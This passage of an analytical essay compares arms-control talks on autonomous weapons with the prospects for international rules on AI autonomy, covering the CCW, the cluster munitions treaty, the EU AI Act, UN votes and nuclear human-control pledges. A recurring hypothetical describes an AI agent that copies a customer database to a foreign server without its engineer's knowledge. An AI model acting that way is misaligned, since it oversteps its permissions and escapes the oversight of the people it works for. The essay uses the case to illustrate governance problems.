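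Governments can also change their minds about which forum to use. In 2007 France described the Oslo process and the CCW as "mutually complementary and reinforcing", which is close to what supporters of a separate process argue today.

The main disagreement is over whether a treaty would influence states that stayed outside it. The American record on mines suggests that it can, but conditions have worsened. The United States has imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, and on the weekend before the November conference its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", as WGCU reports. A government that talks like this is less likely to be influenced by a treaty it has rejected.

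Willing states can pursue both strategies at once. They can work on the instrument in the CCW until 2028 while they prepare a conference elsewhere, and they can send the Article 8 letter whenever they have 65 firm supporters. If the Geneva talks failed, they would have lost time but would have a more detailed draft to take with them. The ICRC's statement after the November conference leaves room for either course. It said that states "must find a way" to deliver the negotiations that 163 governments had asked for, according to Anews.

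### The closest precedent

Supporters of a protocol favour the comparison with blinding lasers, but it was stronger in 2014 than it is now. Because jamming can cut a weapon's link to its operator, armies expect much more from autonomous weapons than anyone expected from blinding lasers. The comparison with nuclear weapons fails for the opposite reason, since no state's survival depends on a munition that searches for radar trucks.

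Cluster munitions are the closest precedent. In both cases, a CCW Review Conference refused to open negotiations, the largest military powers opposed strict rules, and many European states with their own arms industries supported such rules.

The cluster munitions treaty also shows how to ban part of a category. It exempts a weapon that meets five technical conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
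- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each one can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each one has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each one has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions permits the German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search the ground below them for armoured vehicles and fire at what they find. The drafters allowed a weapon with considerable autonomy because it was less likely to leave unexploded bomblets in a field. Negotiators on autonomous weapons could write similar conditions, such as a maximum search time and a rule that only military vehicles may be targeted.

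The comparison with mines and cluster munitions fails because the use of an autonomous weapon is harder to prove. A cluster munition leaves bomblets and casings that investigators can photograph and often trace to a manufacturer. Campaigners used such evidence from the 2006 war in Lebanon to win support for the Oslo process. An autonomous attack may leave the same wreckage as one that a pilot directed. Public pressure on a state outside the treaty depends on knowing what that state did, so it would be weaker for autonomous weapons.

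Another difference is that autonomous weapons are getting cheaper and better, whereas by 2008 several armies already regarded their older cluster munitions as unreliable and were looking for replacements. A state that joined a treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore give up more each year it remained a member.

For these reasons a treaty among willing states would probably have more effect on what its members build and sell than on what happens in attacks. France, Germany and Italy all export weapons and have supported negotiations. If they accepted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer that the expert group deleted in September, checking compliance would depend partly on contracts and export licences, which leave records, and less on a software setting that nobody outside the army can see. The ban would do little about a drone that an army assembles at home from civilian parts.

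## What does this record predict for international rules on AI autonomy in general?

AI autonomy here means how far advanced AI systems may act without human approval, in war or elsewhere. The weapons talks suggest that rival governments will agree on the words "human control" long before they agree on what those words require. Events since 2024 mostly fit this, with two large exceptions. The European Union has written detailed requirements for human oversight into law, and the nuclear powers refused to support a General Assembly text on a principle that several of them had already accepted.

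Outside war, the question mainly concerns AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. Suppose a power company tells an agent to keep its billing system running over a weekend. An engineer allows it to install updates, restart machines and rent extra servers without asking. On Sunday a disk fills up, and the agent copies the customer database to a rented server abroad. The engineer approved the task but never saw that step, much as the officer with the radar munition approved a target description but never saw the truck.

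### Six features compared

| Feature | Autonomous weapons | AI autonomy in general | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definable object | A system that selects and engages targets | Any software with permission to act | Harder |
| Verifiability | A hidden software setting | Large data centres for training, but hidden permissions in use | Easier for training, no easier for use |
| Who holds the capability | Many armies, with ever cheaper parts | A few firms at the frontier | Easier, while it lasts |
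| Existing law | Humanitarian law, which all parties accept | Different national laws | Harder |
| Visible victims | The dead and injured | Scattered and often unnoticed losses | Harder, short of a major accident |
| Danger to the developer | Small | Possibly very large | Easier, if governments believe in it |

The experts in Geneva took until September 2026 to characterise autonomous weapons, even though they could start from a physical act, the use of force against a target. The billing agent performs no such act. The same model may also answer a student's questions or manage servers, depending on what its user lets it do. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) partly avoids this problem by presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Anyone with the training records can check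 that number, but it doesn't measure how freely the model can act. Negotiators could instead list forbidden actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and would then hardly need to define autonomy.

Verification looks more feasible than for weapons, at least while companies are training the most capable models. This training takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips regularly save snapshots of a model during training. The developer would later hand over its training records, and inspectors would check whether the recorded training would produce those snapshots. The idea resembles the protected logs that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for weapons, but records in a data centre are not at risk of being destroyed on impact, as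 a weapon's are. However, the snapshots would only show how a company made the model. The permissions the power company gives it are in a settings file that no foreign inspector sees.

A small number of firms, mostly American and Chinese, develop the most capable general models, so two governments could regulate most of these models. If six firms each had an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting a rule, the chance that all six would accept it would be about 53 per cent. For the CCW's 128 parties, the chance would be about one in 700,000. The concentration also means that no rule works without the American and Chinese governments, which compete over this technology. This concentration may not last, because some developers publish their models for anyone to download and run.

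The Geneva diplomats took a shared vocabulary from humanitarian law, and nearly every paragraph of the September elements relies on it. For the billing agent, data protection law may cover the copied database, contract law the rented server, and criminal law any intrusion into other people's computers, and these laws all differ between countries. Opponents of new international rules therefore cannot say that one agreed body of law already covers everything, which was Russia's main argument about weapons. But drafters also lack the text they would normally start from, which probably matters more because they have to agree on every sentence.

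Campaigners against landmines could bring survivors to a conference. The power company's customers may never learn that the agent copied their data, and if they do, they will struggle to show how it harmed them. But they can complain to their own regulator and vote in their own elections, while the victims of a weapon usually live outside the country whose government used it. This domestic pressure helps national rules more than international ones.

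The greatest difference lies in who suffers if control fails. As an illustration, a government has a selfish reason to restrain its own developers if

*pL > g*

where *g* is what it gains by letting a system act without approval, *p* is the chance that people lose control of the system, and *L* is what the government itself would then lose. A stray munition may hit its own side, but it has one warhead and runs out of fuel. With *g* = 3 and *L* = 5, restraint pays only if *p* exceeds 60 per cent. If an advanced system could spread through its developer's own networks and damage the country around it, *L* might be 100, and restraint would pay above 3 per cent.

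Governments with identical interests can still disagree about *p*. One that puts it at 5 per cent will want limits, while one that puts it at 1 per cent will not. Since the damage could cross borders, the more worried government also has a reason to seek a treaty that limits its rival too. Sharing test results and accident reports might bring their estimates closer. This could not have worked in Geneva, because no exchange of data would have persuaded Russia that its own drones endangered it.

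### Four predictions that could fail

| Prediction | Basis in the weapons talks | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| States will endorse human control in words and keep its content national | All parties accepted "control and human judgment" without a common minimum | Rival powers accept a specific minimum, such as a list of actions that need approval |
| Binding AI rules will exempt defence | Military powers resisted binding limits even on unpopular weapons | A binding general treaty on AI covers a major power's armed forces |
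| Consensus forums will produce non-binding texts | Objections kept the word "negotiate" out of the November 2026 mandate | A consensus forum adopts a binding AI treaty |
| Narrow lines that protect all sides will come first | States banned blinding lasers but not a broad class of weapons | Broad rules come earlier, or the states that a narrow line would protect reject it |

Much of the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so it can show whether the predictions fit past events. This is an easier test than forecasting future ones.

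### Human control in words

On 19 November 2026, two days before the Review Conference ended, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in at least two ways: that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

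These are very different rules. If a person has to take part in any military decision, somebody must be involved when the radar munition selects its truck. If a person only has to be involved in launching a major operation, one general could order an attack with a thousand such munitions and let their software choose every target. Although Bessent was speaking on television and not drafting a treaty, he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip, and his description of its most basic term, the kind of decision it covers, changed from one sentence to the next.

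The Chinese version is broader still. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should make sure that AI "always remains under human control". A government could claim that almost any system with an off switch meets this standard.

A binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, shows the same pattern. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Under Article 8, each party must have adequate requirements for transparency and oversight, "tailored to the specific contexts and risks". That phrase leaves about as much room for interpretation as "context-appropriate" did in the Geneva drafts. One country could require an engineer to approve every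 transfer of customer data, another could require only a monthly audit, and both could claim to comply.

The EU's AI Act goes much further. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. It also contains a rule more concrete than anything in the September elements. If a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

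Twenty-seven governments have therefore shown that states can write down what human control requires. They had advantages that the CCW's parties lack, including a common market, a court that can enforce the rules, and a procedure that prevents any single government from blocking such a law. They are also allies or close partners. So far, the prediction holds for rivals but not for states that already share institutions.

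### Exemptions for defence

Both these European texts leave out the armed forces. Article 3 excludes national defence from the scope of the Council of Europe convention. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, provided they still respect international law. The EU's Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor.

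The word "exclusively" matters for software with several uses. Suppose a company sells the same vehicle-recognition program to a toll-road operator and to the maker of the radar munition. The Act can apply to the toll road's version but not to the munition's. If an army later gives its version to a civilian agency, the Act can apply from then on.

So the prediction holds for both texts, but this is only weak evidence for it, because states were exempting their armed forces from general treaties long before anyone discussed autonomous weapons. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs international civil aviation, does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft. Anyone who knew that history could have predicted the exemptions for AI without following the talks in Geneva.

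The exemptions show that governments want to deal with defence separately, which in practice sends military AI back to consensus forums such as the CCW. States do still accept some binding limits on military technology, since the CCW's own protocols bind armies.

### Texts without obligations

The General Assembly asks for even less in its main text on military AI than in its resolutions on autonomous weapons. The text passed in committee in 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia opposed and 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Its sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, presented an updated version in 2025. The Dutch delegate promised a gradual approach with no fixed endpoint and said the main new element was three days of informal exchanges, as UN Transcripts records.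 The secretariat's cost estimates for the exchanges total about $78,000.

The United States voted for the 2024 text but against this one. Its delegation warned of "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5 (against: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States), with 5 abstentions.

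The United States reacted this strongly to a three-day meeting because it was concerned about what such meetings lead to. The weapons talks also began with a few days of informal discussion, and by 2026 they had a mandate to draft an instrument. A government that has seen this may object to new talks from the start.

According to the same transcript, Russia's delegate complained that the text promotes a Western idea of responsible use, under which military AI should be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy. The delegate said that humanitarian law contains no such criteria. Ten months later, some delegations in Geneva made the same objection to the words "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable".

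The exchange took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. Its official product is a non-binding factual summary by the UN's disarmament office.

Voluntary texts may fail too. In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, outside the UN. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the text from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, according to Reuters. Neither the United States nor China signed. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage governments to share information about their national oversight, as far as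 their security allows. Even non-binding texts may be too much to expect from consensus forums, because the leading powers have also declined to sign them at summits where other countries could go ahead without them.

The Council of Europe convention shows that states can agree on binding rules for AI, but it does not strictly refute a prediction about consensus, because the Council's ministers can adopt a convention by a two-thirds majority. It binds the states that ratify it, and eleven countries from outside the organisation, including the United States, Japan and Israel, helped to negotiate it. The negotiators accepted weak duties in exchange for this wide support. Each party may decide whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies or to deal with companies through "other appropriate measures". Since companies build the most capable systems, this choice lets states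 leave much of the subject outside the convention's obligations. The CCW's own binding protocol on blinding lasers is a better counterexample.

Governments can also negotiate directly with the companies, an option the weapons talks never had. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It supports the idea that an agreement is easier to sign when only a few firms are involved. It is weaker evidence that binding obligations are also easier to agree on, since the firms accepted none.

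### The nuclear line

A rule against letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons should be among the easiest to agree on. It concerns a single action, and a mistaken launch would bring retaliation on the country that made it, so *L* in the earlier inequality is enormous for everyone. Several governments have accepted the principle. On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). France and Britain have a similar policy. India told the First Committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

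None of these five voted for the Assembly's own version. Mexico proposed it in 2025, and the Assembly adopted it that December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine opponents. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained. The text therefore had no support from any nuclear-armed state.

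The wording partly explains this. China and the United States had spoken only of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the entire "command, control and communications systems", which carry information and orders between leaders and forces. A government that lets software sort radar signals for its commanders might accept the narrower promise but worry about the wider one. The Assembly also urged nuclear states to publish policies on the subject and tell "relevant forums" how they apply them.

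But breadth does not explain the French and British votes. Their own pledge, quoted in the same resolution, covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which is arguably just as broad. The voting record suggests a different objection. Reaching Critical Will shows that the committee voted separately on only two paragraphs, one on the technical failings of AI and one that put the subject on the agenda for 2026. No state forced a separate vote on the demand for human control itself.

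Russia was the most open about its reasons. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, the Russian delegate said that such discussions belong mainly among states with nuclear weapons. He called the text premature because states share no definition of AI or of human control, and said that without one, states could interpret any commitment differently. That last point is fair, and it applies equally to the promises nuclear powers have made on their own.

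The resolution therefore counts against the prediction about narrow lines. The states that the line would protect accepted it among themselves but rejected it when it came from the Assembly, even though the Assembly cannot bind them. The order of events also counts against the prediction. The EU's Act entered into force in August 2024 and the Council of Europe convention opened for signature that September, so two broad, binding texts came before the narrow American and Chinese statement.

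One could rescue the idea by limiting it to rivals that both have the capability, and by expecting declarations instead of rules. That version fits the evidence so far, but it was drawn from that evidence, so it needs to be tested on new cases. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an April 2026 analysis from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. That divide was just as plain a year after the vote. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, at a conference that all nine of those states had boycotted, according to WSOC-TV's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

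Talks between the United States and China could provide a new case. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI that was to meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council calls it an "AI" dialogue.

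In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If rivals disagree about *p*, test methods and incident reports are a sensible place to start. But six days after the speech, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test how far the thaw in relations could go.

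The channel could become something like the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. That agreement was binding, narrow and useful to both. It also obliged each side to keep improving its safeguards against unauthorised use "as it deems necessary", so each country still decided for itself what control required. If the two powers agreed a similar binding rule on AI incidents before any wider text, that would support the narrower version of the prediction.

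### What scholars make of the comparison

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that rules on these weapons would set a precedent for governing more powerful AI. If he is right, governments that fail to agree on a protocol in Geneva also lose practice and trust that they will need later. But the argument is hard to test, and the EU passed its AI Act even though the weapons talks were making little progress.

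Drawing on a longer history, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that agreements depend on how much states want them and whether they can work. States want a ban more when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising and brings little military advantage. A ban works better when its line is clear, others can see violations, and few countries have to join. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is very unlikely and narrower limits have better prospects. Their account fits the nuclear vote badly, since the line was fairly clear and only nine countries mattered. To explain that vote, they would also have to consider who proposes the rule.

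Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, doubts that human control would be enough even if states agreed on it. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), he draws on the idea of "normal accidents", failures that arise in complex, tightly connected systems even when nobody does anything unusual. The billing agent, the server company's software and an automatic backup could each work as designed and still, together, spread the database across three countries before the engineer reads the first alert. On this view, a treaty that requires only a responsible human may give people false confidence. Maas also finds some encouragement in nuclear history, where shared norms and communities of experts helped slow the spread of weapons.

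Others think weapons are the wrong comparison for AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI resembles the combustion engine or electricity more than a weapon. Nobody has negotiated a treaty on electricity in general, and on his view nobody should expect one on AI. This is a good objection to treating AI as a single object, but a weaker one to comparing rules on autonomy, because states did agree on rules for particular uses of engines, such as who may drive a car across a border.

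In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. They expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and people to keep control by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they consider hard to enforce and likely to make societies more fragile. If they are right, *p* is small, national regulators can handle the billing agent, and the failure of a weapons treaty has little bearing on anything that matters. If loss of control is a serious danger, the developer's own exposure to it is the main reason to expect more agreement than in Geneva. Disagreement over the analogy therefore stems largely from disagreement about the risk.

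*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, instead takes the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering as its models. A new organisation would certify that a country regulates AI properly, and its members would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries. A government that disliked the standard could stay out, but it would lose trade and could not stop the others from adopting it. The proposal excludes military AI, an exemption we would expect from the record of the weapons talks.

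### How much one case can show

The tests above contain fewer independent observations than they seem to. The Assembly voted on autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear command on the same morning in December 2025, and the five governments that opposed the military AI text also voted against the other two. Their votes on military AI largely repeat the evidence from their votes on weapons that year, so they add little support for a general conclusion about AI.

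The United States reversed its position on military AI when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, so a forecast based on its 2026 position may hold only until the next change of administration. Russia's opposition has been steadier and is a better basis for prediction, but Russia matters less for civilian AI than for weapons.

Selection bias also limits what the weapons talks can predict. People looking for a precedent notice them because they are long, public and unfinished, while agreements that work attract little attention. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, a binding treaty from 1944, bars pilotless aircraft from flying over another member's territory without that state's permission. Few people cite this rule in debates about autonomy, perhaps because it has caused so little trouble. It is narrow, protects every member's airspace and exempts the armed forces.

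A ban that almost every government supports can still fail if some of them will accept only a wider one, as happened at the UN with human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human babies, a practice hardly any government wanted to permit. The United States and others insisted on banning all human cloning, including for medical research. After four years the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Negotiators on AI could repeat the mistake if, for example, they made a ban on autonomous nuclear launch depend on rules for the whole command system.

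The CCW decides by consensus, so its record is a poor guide to forums that don't. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, and they restrict trade in those chemicals with non-members. Every UN member has joined. Ozone depletion also resembled the problem of advanced AI, in that a few companies made most of the chemicals and the damage threatened those companies' own countries.

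The Montreal Protocol differed in that scientists could measure the gases in the atmosphere and industry could develop substitutes. The nearest substitute for an autonomous agent is one that stops and asks a person. For a power company, that means the modest expense of paying an engineer to work on Sunday. But a company may lose its place in the market if its agents wait for answers while a rival's write software all night. Governments that see AI as a contest between nations reason the same way.

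Finally, AI has no single forum that one government could block. In 2025 the subject appeared on the agendas of many intergovernmental bodies inside and outside the UN, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. A state that loses patience with one body can take its proposal to another, which supporters of a weapons treaty have been reluctant to do. But governments can also choose the forum where they have to commit to the least, as the United States did in September 2026 when it signed a voluntary accord with its own companies three weeks after the experts in Geneva adopted their elements.
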